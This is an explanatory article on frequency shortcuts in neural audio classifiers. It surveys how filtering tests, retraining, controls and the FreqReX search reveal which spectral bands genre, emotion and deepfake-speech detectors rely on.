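# Frequency shortcuts in neural audio classifiers: which spectral bands models rely on

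## What is a frequency shortcut in an audio classifier?

An audio classifier takes a recording and returns a label, such as a musical genre, an emotion, the source of a sound, or whether the recording is real or synthetic. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to match sounds to labels. In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar studied a genre classifier that scored well on a standard music collection partly by using rumble too low for people to hear. The rumble seems to be a by-product of how the collection was made, and Sturm and Flexer (2023) point out in *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* that it is irrelevant to a human listener.

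This kind of reliance is called a frequency shortcut. A classifier can have one only in the parts of the spectrum that its input includes.

### From sound to label

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. For example, *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) analyzes a dance-music classifier whose input is ten seconds of single-channel music sampled at 22,050 Hz, or 220,500 numbers.

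A digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, the Nyquist limit. Frequencies above that limit can't be distinguished from lower ones. At 16,000 samples per second, a 9 kHz cosine wave gives exactly the same numbers as one at 7 kHz, so a recorder has to filter out everything above 8 kHz before it samples. Audio sampled at 16 kHz, a common rate in speech work, therefore ends at 8 kHz, while telephone audio sampled at 8 kHz ends at 4 kHz, and audio sampled at the CD rate of 44.1 kHz ends at 22.05 kHz, a little above the range of human hearing. Converting 16 kHz files to 44.1 kHz leaves the spectrum above 8 kHz empty, and if most of those files share a label, the empty band alone predicts it.

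Raw samples show little about frequency to the eye, and most systems convert them into a spectrogram, a table of signal strength with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The usual tool is the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts the signal into short overlapping windows and measures how strongly each one oscillates at each of a set of frequencies:

X(m, k) = Σ x(n + mH) · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), with n running from 0 to N − 1

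Here x is the signal, N the number of samples in a window, H the step between windows, and w a weighting that fades each window at its edges. The squared magnitude |X(m, k)|² is the energy in column m (time) and row k (frequency), and row k corresponds to a frequency of k/N times the sampling rate. With 16 kHz audio, windows of 400 samples (25 ms) and steps of 160 samples (10 ms), the rows are 40 Hz apart and the table has 100 columns per second of audio. Longer windows would separate neighbouring frequencies better but blur events in time.

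Many classifiers then compress the rows onto the mel scale, which imitates the way human hearing spaces out pitch. The survey *Deep Learning for Audio Signal Processing* (Purwins, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting log-mel spectrum as a popular feature across audio domains. One common conversion is m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. If 64 bands are spaced evenly in mels between 0 and 8 kHz, neighbouring bands are about 30 Hz apart near the bottom and about 320 Hz apart near the top. Nineteen bands are centred below 800 Hz, but only two are centred between 7.2 and 8 kHz, a range of the same width. A cue at the top of the spectrum therefore loses its fine structure, but it can still be useful because two consistently bright or dark rows may be enough for a classifier.

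This first stage, the front end, can also exclude a band. Sturm's dance-music classifier used 64 filters with centres from 110 Hz to 4.43 kHz, so energy far outside that range could hardly affect the result. Other networks learn their filters from the waveform instead of using fixed ones.

The network's final layer produces a score z_c for each class c, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. A detector of synthetic speech may need only one score and a threshold. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. The standard objective has no term that depends on which rows of the spectrogram produced the score.

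### Three reasons why a band can predict the label

A frequency shortcut is a classifier's reliance on spectral content that predicts the label in the dataset but lies outside what the task's designers want to measure. An experimenter can test for reliance by filtering the sound, but deciding whether the content belongs to the task requires judgement. A classifier's dependence on a narrow band could have three different explanations.

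The band may carry real evidence. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, removed one band at a time from recordings in which a voice and a background sound could each be real or fake. One of their detectors used XLS-R, a network pretrained on speech. On fake voices, its equal error rate (EER, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent) rose most when the band below 0.8 kHz went, from 21.21% to 32.53%. There is an independent reason to think that this region holds traces of synthesis. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, estimated the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, in about 25,000 recordings. It averaged 666 Hz in real speech and 553 Hz in synthetic speech, and the difference persisted when they controlled for the speaker. A detector that used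 this difference would be narrow, but it wouldn't be taking a shortcut. (It wouldn't catch everything either: the output of one of the six synthesis systems averaged about 660 Hz.)

The band may instead carry an accident of the dataset. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained wav2vec 2.0, another pretrained speech network, to identify people with Alzheimer's disease in the Pitt corpus, a set of spoken picture descriptions. Accuracy was 97.2% on the original recordings and 98.9% when they cut out all the speech and trained on the joined silences. After noise reduction and volume normalisation, the silences gave only 63.1%, and untreated silences from a Mandarin dataset gave 57.3%. The most likely explanation, which Liu and colleagues give, is that background noise and other recording conditions differed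 between patients and healthy speakers. They don't tie the cue to one band, but the genre rumble is the same kind of accident confined to a narrow band.

The Pitt corpus is probably not an exception. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports a similar test on five other clinical speech collections, in which non-speech segments often did as well as full recordings or better. On TORGO, a collection of speech from people with and without the motor disorder dysarthria, non-speech segments had a weighted F1-score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.90, against 0.87 for full recordings. On MDVR-KCL, a Parkinson's collection, the same features scored only 0.46 on non-speech segments, against 0.74 on full recordings. TORGO has only 15 speakers, about a fifth of them in the test set, so the 0.03 gap means little, but it is surprising that the non-speech score was even close.

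Finally, a cue can be genuine and still disappear in deployment. When the background sound was the fake part, removing 7.2–8 kHz raised the EER of Ge and colleagues' XLS-R detector from 9.50% to 26.15%. They interpret this as evidence of synthesis at the upper edge of the spectrum, though band removal alone can't rule out another accident of how the files were prepared. Even if the cue is genuine, a telephone channel that samples at 8 kHz would remove it, because it carries nothing above 4 kHz.

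Sukhdeve and colleagues measured how transmission affects a set of cues. They trained a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network, on 36 acoustic features of clean speech. Its EER was 9.5% on clean recordings and 23.5% on a test set that had passed through seven transmission conditions, several of them telephone standards. That test set also contained synthesis methods absent from training, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the codecs. The 13.1 percentage point difference between the best and worst transmission conditions is better evidence that the channel matters.

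Sometimes a change to the audio moves the cue to a different frequency without removing it. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* that detectors of AI-generated music with near-perfect accuracy on raw tracks collapse after a simple change of speed or pitch. Playing a track 5% faster shifts a spectral peak from 5 kHz to 5.25 kHz, so the trace remains intact but appears in a different row of the spectrogram.

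### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Researchers usually train a classifier on one part of a collection and test it on the rest. Suppose that in a two-class collection, a 50 Hz mains hum is present in 95% of the recordings in class A and 5% of those in class B. A classifier that checks only for the hum scores 95% on the held-out part, because the hum is distributed the same way there. A classifier that uses real evidence and is right 95% of the time gets the same score. On recordings from another building, where the hum is equally common in both classes, the hum detector drops to 50% and the other classifier stays at 95%. The first test could not distinguish the two, and a larger held-out set would only have measured the same 95% more precisely.

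Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, demonstrated this with real sounds. They trained one network on clips of liquids in which a woman was also speaking, and another on liquid clips without female speech. On test clips like those each was trained on, the first network's recall was 0.847 and the second's was 0.829. (Recall is averaged over liquid and non-liquid clips, so guessing gives 0.5.) On clips without speech, the first network's recall was only 0.579, barely above guessing, compared with 0.829 for the second.

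Results were similar for birdsong paired with wind (0.889 with wind in the test clips, 0.713 without) and for two other pairs. Dogs paired with ticking clocks showed no significant drop, so a network won't necessarily use a correlation in the data. These cues are whole sounds rather than frequency bands, but the logic of the test also applies to bands.

Music researchers call a system that passes such a test for the wrong reason a "horse", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Hans had learned to respond to involuntary cues from his questioners. According to Sturm, this escaped notice partly because the cues were nearly undetectable and partly because many observers took the correct answers as proof of the ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the cause by changing how people asked the same questions, since more sums asked in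 the usual way would never have revealed it.

Sturm and Flexer did the equivalent for dance music, using 698 excerpts with eight labels, such as waltz and tango. Simple classifiers reached 66% to 72% accuracy, compared with 12% to 16% for random or constant guesses. Competition rules fix the tempo of each dance, so a classifier can often infer the label from tempo alone, without recognising rhythm. When Sturm and Flexer stretched or compressed the test recordings in time, without altering pitch, accuracy changed with the amount of stretching, even though a waltz played 10% slower still has a waltz rhythm.

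Even here, it takes some thought to tell evidence for a label from an accidental correlation. Competition rules distinguish a Viennese waltz from an ordinary waltz partly by tempo, so tempo is arguably part of the task of telling those two apart.

Using a larger pretrained model does not necessarily remove a shortcut. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark that swaps the backgrounds behind target sounds, found that large pretrained audio models still rely on background when they learn a class from a few examples. A new test set helps only if the accidental cue is absent from it or no longer correlates with the label. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) warn that a model can falsely appear to generalise better when a new set of images happens to contain the old shortcut.

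### Two meanings of "high frequency"

Many audio networks process the spectrogram as an image, so "high frequency" can mean two things. Acoustic frequency is the rate at which the air vibrates, and a sound with a higher acoustic frequency occupies a higher row of the spectrogram. Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness changes across the image, so high spatial frequency means fine detail in any row. Along the time axis, spatial frequency is also called modulation frequency and is also measured in hertz, which makes it easier to confuse with acoustic frequency.

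Take a 200 Hz tone, about the pitch of many women's speaking voices, that swells and fades 20 times a second:

x(t) = (1 + cos(2π · 20t)) · sin(2π · 200t)

Multiplying this out gives a sum of three steady tones at 180, 200 and 220 Hz, so all the acoustic energy sits at the bottom of a spectrogram that reaches 8 kHz. But with 100 columns per second, those bottom rows go from bright to dark and back every five columns. That is a rate of 20 Hz, two fifths of the fastest alternation the columns can show (their Nyquist limit, 50 Hz). The sound is therefore low in acoustic frequency but fairly high in spatial frequency. A steady hiss between 4 and 8 kHz is the opposite, because it fills the upper half of the spectrogram with an even grey, apart from the grain of the noise.

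What a filter removes depends on whether it acts on the waveform or the picture. A low-pass filter on the waveform with a 1 kHz cutoff keeps the pulsing tone and deletes the hiss. A low-pass filter on the picture is a blur, which smooths the pulsing away and leaves the hiss more or less as it was. The picture also depends on the window length. For the same sound, switching from 25 ms to 200 ms windows replaces the flicker with three thin, steady lines at 180, 200 and 220 Hz, because the fine detail moves from the time axis to the frequency axis.

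The distinction also affects what people can hear. A 10 Hz modulation of an audible tone is easy to hear as a flutter, but a pure 10 Hz tone is below the normal range of hearing. The rumble in the genre recordings was low in acoustic frequency, like the pure tone.

### Competing definitions

Authors disagree about whether a shortcut has to reduce accuracy, and on which data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. By this definition, a detector that depends on 7.2–8 kHz has a shortcut if it fails on telephone audio that lacks the band, even if the cue is genuine. If shortcuts are instead defined by the purpose of the task, the same cue is not a shortcut because, although fragile, it is evidence of what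 the detector is meant to detect. Under this second definition, the rumble in the genre recordings would still be a shortcut even if every future recording had it and accuracy never fell.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) study spatial frequency in images. They also count lower accuracy on familiar data as an effect of shortcuts, because removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy on the original source by up to 10%. Ge and colleagues found a loosely similar result in audio. They tested a detector that uses Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio, and its equal error rate (EER) on fake speech fell from 23.74% to 21.39% when they removed 7.2–8 kHz. The parallel is loose because they didn't retrain the detector on filtered audio, and some of the fake speech came from a generator that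 was absent from training.

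## How do filtering tests show which bands a model uses?

Ge and colleagues got the band-by-band error rates above from a filtering test. Such a test needs no access to a model's internals, so it works for any classifier that accepts audio:

1. Freeze the weights of a trained model.
2. Score the model on an unfiltered test set, to get a baseline.
3. Pass every test recording through a filter, and leave the rest of the preprocessing alone.
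4. Score the same model on the filtered recordings.
5. Repeat with other cutoffs, and plot the score against the cutoff.

What the plot can show depends on the type of filter.

| Filter | What remains of the sound | What the result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-pass, cutoff moving up | Everything below the cutoff | How much of the spectrum the model needs, counting from the bottom |
| High-pass, cutoff moving down | Everything above the cutoff | How much it needs, counting from the top |
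| Band-pass | One band | Whether that band is sufficient |
| Band-stop | Everything except one band | Whether that band is necessary |

Low-pass and high-pass sweeps measure how much a band helps when it is added to the frequencies already let through. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85% as a low-pass cutoff moves from 2 to 3 kHz, the content between 2 and 3 kHz helps when everything below 2 kHz is also present. The same band may be useless alone, and it may not raise accuracy in a high-pass sweep, where it is added to everything above 3 kHz.

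Testing a grid of lower and upper cutoffs covers more cases. In *Filtered Feelings*, a bachelor's thesis on speech emotion, Van Gisteren (2024) ran a wav2vec 2.0 classifier on band-pass filtered versions of a test set and plotted the results as heat maps, with the lower cutoff on one axis and the upper cutoff on the other. Accuracy was 74.45% in the traditional telephone band (300 to 3,400 Hz), 92.72% with a filter spanning the full range, and 92.85% with no filter. The full-range run is an easy control that shows the filtering code itself barely affects accuracy. The size of the drop in the telephone band is less certain, because the test recordings came from the same collection that the classifier's makers used to train it, and the makers report an accuracy of only 78.7%.

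The choice of metric also affects which changes a filtering test can detect. Accuracy is an average, so a model that is 90% accurate before and after filtering may still have changed its decision on up to a fifth of the clips, by correcting every old error and making as many new ones. The EER can miss a shift in the model's scores, because the experimenter finds a new threshold for each filtered test set. If a filter lowers every score by the same amount, the EER doesn't change, but a detector with a fixed threshold would make many more mistakes.

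In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) set the threshold on clean audio and kept it fixed. They then reported the relative change in detection cost, a weighted sum of missed fakes and false alarms. Relative changes can mislead when the baseline is tiny. Removing 0–2 kHz multiplied one detector's cost by 34, but only from 0.004 to about 0.14. A second detector's cost grew ninefold, from 0.203 to about 1.8, which is far worse in absolute terms.

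### One protocol in detail

Ge and colleagues adapted their test from *Investigating self-supervised front ends for speech spoofing countermeasures* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2021). They divided the range from 0 to 8 kHz into six bands and removed one band at a time from the raw waveform. They applied the filters only when testing the trained detectors, and did not retrain them. They tested twelve models (four detectors, each trained from three different random seeds) on the unfiltered recordings and the six filtered versions.

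The last column of the table shows how many bands of the 64-band mel front end described earlier are centred in each removed band.

| Band removed | Width | Filter | Mel bands affected, of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.8 kHz | 0.8 kHz | High-pass | 19 |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 1.6 kHz | Band-stop | 19 |
| 2.4–4 kHz | 1.6 kHz | Band-stop | 11 |
| 4–5.6 kHz | 1.6 kHz | Band-stop | 7 |
| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 1.6 kHz | Band-stop | 6 |
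| 7.2–8 kHz | 0.8 kHz | Low-pass | 2 |

The bands at the two ends need only a one-sided filter, since nothing lies beyond them.

All of these were eighth-order Butterworth filters in zero-phase form. A Butterworth filter is one whose response stays as flat as possible in the range it keeps, without ripples. The order sets how steeply it cuts. For a high-pass filter of order n with cutoff f_c, the share of the power that passes at frequency f is

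1 / (1 + (f_c/f)^(2n))

A Butterworth high-pass filter of any order passes half the power at its cutoff. With a cutoff of 800 Hz, a third-order filter still passes 31% of the power at 700 Hz, while an eighth-order filter passes about 11%. A higher order therefore gives a sharper cut, but Van Gisteren settled on order three because higher orders destroyed the speech and left a high-pitched noise. Rounding error is the likely cause, and computing a steep filter as a chain of second-order filters usually avoids it.

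A zero-phase filter keeps the frequencies in a sound aligned in time. An ordinary filter delays some frequencies more than others, mostly near the cutoff, which smears clicks. A model might respond to the smearing rather than to the missing band. To prevent this, the experimenter filters the recording, reverses it in time, filters it again and reverses it back, so that the delays of the second pass cancel those of the first. This method requires the whole recording in advance, which is not a problem in a laboratory test. It also causes faint ringing before sharp sounds as well as after them.

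Because the sound goes through the filter twice, the share of power that passes is squared. The eighth-order filter now passes about 1% of the power at 700 Hz and a quarter at the cutoff. It also removes about a quarter of the power at 900 Hz, a frequency it was supposed to keep.

Wang and Yamagishi used tenth-order filters and a seventh stopband, 0–0.1 kHz, which lies inside the lowest of the other six. This band contains direct-current offset (a constant shift of the whole waveform) and mains hum. Removing 0–0.8 kHz strongly affected their detectors with pretrained speech networks, but removing 0–0.1 kHz did not, so these detectors did not depend on hum. A nested band like this is a simple way to test a suspected recording artefact separately from the speech around it.

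### Filtering at test time and retraining

Filtering the test audio shows which bands a particular trained model uses. To find out what information a band contains, the experimenter has to filter the training data as well and train a new model on it. Papers call both methods "sub-band analysis", and it's easy to cite results from one as evidence for the other.

In *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) retrained their classifiers on filtered audio. The classifiers were Gaussian mixture models, which are older and simpler than neural networks, and the data came from ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark of synthetic and converted speech. They moved the lower and upper cutoffs in steps of 400 Hz between 0 and 8 kHz, and for each pair they filtered the entire database and trained the classifier again. This gives up to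 210 frequency ranges for each front end. Retraining that many times is practical with a small model but takes a lot of compute with a large one.

The 7.6–8 kHz band alone was enough for a near-zero equal error rate (EER) on three of the fake-speech methods, with either of the two front ends tested. Yet with one of those front ends, the classifier trained on the full spectrum had EERs of 12.86%, 6.31% and 13.94% on the same methods. The full spectrum includes 7.6–8 kHz, so the classifier made poor use of almost perfect evidence in its input.

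The front end probably explains this result. Both front ends in this experiment produced cepstral coefficients, a few dozen numbers that describe the overall shape of the spectrum. *Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers* points out that this kind of analysis averages information across the full spectrum, which can hide a cue confined to one band. Tak and colleagues removed the other bands, so those bands no longer diluted the cue.

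A network can also fail to use a band that its front end preserves. Şirin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on images, where the frequencies are spatial. When they removed one frequency component at a time from the test images, without retraining the network, they found that most of its accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequencies. When they retrained the network without those frequencies, its accuracy rose and it used a wider range of higher ones, so the fine detail had been informative all along. Once a network has reduced its error with one cue, training does not push it to learn a second, even if the second is better.

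The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. A model may lose 30 points when a band is removed at test time, while a model trained without the band does just as well as the original. The first model then relies on a band that the task doesn't require. A poor result after retraining is weaker evidence than a good one, because it only shows that this kind of classifier failed to find anything useful in the band.

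### When two bands carry the same evidence

In a hypothetical two-class task where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a trained model scores 90% on the full spectrum, 85% on the low band alone and 80% on the high band alone. With only two bands, keeping one is the same as removing the other, so removing the high band lowers accuracy by 5 points and removing the low band lowers it by 10.

Band-stop tests alone understate how much the model relies on each band, because the model does nearly as well with only the other one. The losses from removing each band separately add up to 15 points, but removing both would eliminate the model's entire 40-point advantage over guessing. The other 25 points come from evidence present in both bands, so the model loses them only when both are removed.

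The sweeps give contradictory accounts of the same model. In a low-pass sweep the high band arrives last and adds 5 points, from 85% to 90%. In a high-pass sweep it arrives first and adds 30, from 50% to 80%. One way to settle the matter is to average a band's contribution over every order in which the bands could arrive, which game theorists call the Shapley value:

- low band: (35 + 10) / 2 = 22.5 points
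- high band: (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 points

These do add up to 40, but the calculation requires testing every combination of bands. Six bands have 64 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

SoundLIME, an explanation method for audio models, takes a cheaper route. In the version that Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, examined, it divides a spectrogram into ten bands or ten stretches of time, blanks out random combinations of them, and fits a linear formula that gives each part a weight. Even this takes a lot of sampling. When Mishra and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same excerpts, blanking stretches of time, the three most influential parts became reasonably stable only from about 50,000 random samples. (Searches over single frequencies push the problem further still.)

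It makes sense to run at least band-pass and band-stop tests on the same bands. If a model performs well with only one band and removing that band barely hurts performance, the model has a substitute for it elsewhere in the spectrum.

### Does the model miss the band, or react to the filter?

A recording with a frequency band removed is unlike anything in most training sets. A classifier might fail on it because the sound is unfamiliar, even if the classifier never used the missing band.

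Rubio and colleagues removed 0–2 kHz from only the fake clips in one run and from both classes in another. For a detector with a frozen XLS-R front end, filtering only the fakes reduced the detection cost by 34%, while filtering both classes multiplied it by 17. The threshold and the filtered fakes were the same in both runs, so the whole difference comes from real speech that the detector now rejected. The detector may have lost its evidence that the speech was real, or it may have treated the missing band as a sign of fakery, and these two runs can't separate the explanations. Detectors don't always treat a missing band as a sign of fakery, however. In a fine-tuned version of the detector, filtering only the fakes multiplied the detection cost by 15, which means that many of the filtered fakes passed as real.

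Filtering may lower a model's accuracy because the filtered audio is unfamiliar, not because the model relied on the missing band. This doesn't matter when testing how a model will do on telephone calls, since a drop on telephone-band audio answers that question whatever the cause. When testing what evidence the model uses, a first check is to remove bands of similar width elsewhere in the spectrum. If unfamiliarity alone were responsible, removing any of these bands should do similar damage. In practice, the damage often varies a great deal from band to band, and between detectors that receive identical filtered audio. This weakens the objection without removing it, since a model may be more sensitive to some unfamiliar gaps than to others.

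A better control replaces the removed band with the same band from another recording. Suppose a model scores 88% when the donor recordings have the same label as the originals and 60% when they have the other label (invented figures again). Both test sets contain the same kind of splice, and the harmonics of two voices won't line up across the join in either set, so the splice can't explain the 28-point gap. The model must be using information about the label in that band. Using a recording as its own donor also checks the filters, since the output should match the original.

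Noise is a simpler filling and avoids leaving the band empty, but the model may react to the noise. Mishra and colleagues compared five fillings on a network that detects singing: zeros, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's average, and Gaussian noise. For all eight excerpts they examined, the three parts that SoundLIME ranked as most influential overlapped little between fillings. Zeros are especially misleading if the front end has standardised each row of the spectrogram to a mean of zero, because they then insert the average level instead of silence. Mishra and colleagues found the excerpt's average the most suitable filling, but only for stretches of time and for this one network. The same may not hold for frequency bands, so a result is more reliable if it holds under several fillings.

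### Loudness, energy and the edges of the band

Filtering out a band makes a recording quieter, but many systems then scale every recording to the same average power. If the removed band held 90% of the power, the filtered recording is 10 dB weaker than the original, and the system multiplies its amplitude by about 3.2. This raises every remaining band in the spectrogram by 10 dB, so removing one band changes all the others too.

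There are two remedies. One is to compute the scaling factor from the unfiltered recording and apply it to the filtered one. The other is to leave the spectrum whole and change only the level, to see how much of the drop loudness explains. Rubio and colleagues included such a test, in which they set the peaks of the recordings to about 0.65 or 0.45. In the detector whose cost rose by a factor of 34 when 0–2 kHz disappeared, the level changes raised it by 22% at most. Loudness wasn't the explanation there. (Wang and Yamagishi applied no feature normalisation in the first place, which avoids part of the problem.)

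Removing a wide band also tends to take out more energy than removing a narrow one, and in speech, removing a low band takes out more than removing a high band of the same width. A large drop in performance may therefore only mean that little sound was left. To control for this, testers can remove a band with the same energy from another part of the spectrum. For speech, this could mean comparing the removal of the whole 4–8 kHz band with the removal of a thin slice below 1 kHz. If both cuts take out the same energy but one lowers performance much more, energy doesn't explain the difference. Matching energy can't be the only comparison, because a faint band can carry a decisive cue. In the experiment by Tak and colleagues, the top 400 Hz of the spectrum was enough to detect three kinds of fake speech.

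Filters let through some power just beyond the cutoff. In the example with the 800 Hz cutoff, 1% of the power survives at 700 Hz. That is a reduction of only 20 dB, and a log spectrogram shows patterns at that level quite clearly, so a model can keep using a band that the experimenter believes is gone. Moving the cutoff by 100 or 200 Hz, or using a steeper filter, shows whether the result depends on the filter's edge. For models that take spectrograms, overwriting the band's rows directly is cleaner, but the experimenter must again choose what to fill them with.

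Experimenters can make bands equally wide in hertz or in mels, and the two scales divide the spectrum differently. In the table of Ge and colleagues' bands, 0.8–2.4 kHz and 5.6–7.2 kHz are equally wide in hertz, but the first covers 19 of the 64 mel bands and the second only 6. Six bands of equal width in mels would have inner boundaries at about 365, 920, 1,770, 3,060 and 5,020 Hz, so the top one would span almost 3 kHz. Neither division is right for every model. Mel widths suit a classifier with a mel front end, but there is no particular reason to use them for a network like XLS-R, which takes the raw waveform. If the ranking of the bands changes with the scale, it partly reflects how the experimenter divided the spectrum.

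Two networks with the same design and training data can also use different bands because their training started from different random numbers. Scores on unfiltered audio can hide this. For fake background sounds, the EERs of Ge and colleagues' three XLS-R detectors had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points on unfiltered audio and 2.47 with 7.2–8 kHz removed. Removing 4–5.6 kHz raised the average EER by 0.93 points, but the standard deviation was 1.64, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Three seeds are enough to show that results vary between training runs, but too few to measure that variation well. Checking how much the results depend on the choice of test recordings requires a separate method, such as resampling the clips.

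Even with good controls, a filtering test does not settle whether the band is a shortcut. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in performance in their own spectral tests could mean that the filter removed a quirk of the dataset or that it hid genuine traces of synthesis. They favour genuine traces for 0–2 kHz, because every detector did worse when that band was filtered out of both classes, whatever augmentation had been used in training. This is plausible but not conclusive, because all of the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, and a quirk of that dataset that survived the augmentation would have produced the same pattern.

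## How few frequencies are enough to fix or flip a decision?

A filtering test removes whole bands, usually hundreds of hertz wide, with edges that the experimenter chose in advance. A computer search can be much finer, looking anywhere in the spectrum for the smallest set of frequencies on which a model still gives its original label. Kelly and Chockler (2026) do this in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* with FreqReX, a tool they first tried on music and singing in January 2026. FreqReX needs only the model's outputs and adapts a method for images described in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026).

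### What counts as one frequency

FreqReX applies the Fourier transform to the entire recording, not to short windows. Thirty seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second is 480,000 numbers, which the transform turns into about 240,000 components between 0 and 8 kHz, spaced 1/30 Hz apart. The recording is the sum of these components:

x(n) = Σ A_k · cos(2πkn/N + φ_k), with k running from 0 to N/2

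Here N is the number of samples, and A_k and φ_k are the amplitude and phase of component k. Each component is a pure tone that lasts the whole thirty seconds. Changing A_k therefore adds that tone or makes it louder or quieter throughout the clip.

A musical note is much wider than a single frequency component. Concert A, at 440 Hz, is component 13,200, but a half-second note at that pitch spreads most of its energy over roughly 2 Hz, or about 60 components. These reinforce each other while the note sounds and cancel out before and after. Removing one hardly changes the note, but leaves a very faint tone in the rest of the clip.

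The spacing also depends on clip length. A four-second recording has only 32,000 components, a quarter of a hertz apart, so changing "one frequency" is a coarser edit than in a thirty-second music excerpt.

### The definitions and the search

To test a set of frequencies, FreqReX sets all the others to zero, converts the result back into sound and runs the model on it. The set is sufficient if the model still gives its original label and no smaller subset produces that label. Two other definitions add further conditions, and Kelly and Chockler renamed those two between January and April.

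| Condition on the set | Name in January 2026 | Name in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the label when alone | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Keeps the label when alone, and removing it from the recording changes the label | Necessary | Complete |
| The same, and the model is as confident as on the full recording | Complete | 1-complete |

In practice, the model also had to keep at least half its original confidence. If it gave "jazz" a score of 0.9 on the full recording, the score on the reduced one had to be at least 0.45.

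Testing every subset of 240,000 components is impossible, so the search works from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the spectrum into a few parts, and run the model on different combinations of them.
2. Give each part a responsibility of 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of parts in the smallest combination that includes it and keeps the label.
3. Divide the responsible parts further and repeat, to build up a ranking of frequencies.
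4. Starting from silence, add frequencies in order of rank until the label returns. This gives a sufficient set.
5. Keep adding until the frequencies left out no longer produce the label by themselves. This gives a necessary set in the January sense.

Suppose the lowest quarter of the spectrum is enough on its own to produce the label "jazz". Its responsibility is then 1. If two other quarters produce that label only together, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

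The greedy procedure adds frequencies in a fixed order without looking for better combinations, so it can miss a smaller sufficient set. A recording may also have several sufficient sets with little in common. A result of 1% therefore means that one set containing 1% of the frequencies is enough, though the model may still use the other 99%.

### How much of the spectrum the models needed

The January experiments tested five publicly available genre classifiers, each fine-tuned from a larger pretrained network: AST, Wav2Vec2, Whisper and two versions of DistilHuBERT. The music came from GTZAN, a popular but flawed collection of 1,000 excerpts in ten genres. Three other models classified emotion in 1,014 sung clips from RAVDESS, a set of recordings by 24 actors.

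The average size of a sufficient set varied enormously with the genre and the model.

| Genre | Smallest average for any model | Largest average for any model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 0.11% (Wav2Vec2) | 2.22% (second DistilHuBERT) |
| Hip-hop | 0.11% (second DistilHuBERT) | 4.67% (AST) |
| Jazz | 0.30% (Whisper) | 9.64% (AST) |
| Country | 10.38% (Whisper) | 22.39% (Wav2Vec2) |
| Rock | 10.51% (Whisper) | 40.39% (first DistilHuBERT) |
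| Disco | 7.93% (AST) | 41.23% (Whisper) |

The smallest share, 0.11%, is about 264 components with a combined width of less than 9 Hz. The largest, 41.23%, is about 99,000 components with a combined width of about 3.3 kHz, though they need not form one continuous band.

The Wav2Vec2 model may label 264 frequency components "classical" because that is its default label, rather than because it recognises classical music from them. FreqReX also ran the models on what was left of each recording after removing the frequencies it had found. The two DistilHuBERT models often labelled this remainder hip-hop (409 times for one, 280 for the other), while Wav2Vec2 and Whisper mostly labelled it classical. For each of these four models, that genre also had the smallest sufficient sets. If a model calls almost anything left of a recording "classical", almost any 264 components will be sufficient for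 that label.

Even complete silence isn't neutral. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, set whole spectrograms to zero and ran three general-purpose sound classifiers on them. The top label was "Silence" for two of the classifiers and "Music" for the third. One way to check the small sets would be to keep the same number of components at random. If the label survives that too, the search has found the model's default answer and not its evidence. (This is less of a worry for rock and disco, where the models needed much more of the recording before they gave the label.)

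For hip-hop, metal and pop, the necessary sets of the AST model and one DistilHuBERT model had a small peak near 8 kHz. The FreqReX paper calls this curious on the grounds that the region isn't musical. But cymbals and hi-hats have plenty of energy there, so the peak could reflect real instruments. It could also be an artefact, because 8 kHz is the Nyquist limit of audio sampled at 16 kHz, and the filter used in resampling to that rate gradually reduces frequencies just below the limit. The frequency counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

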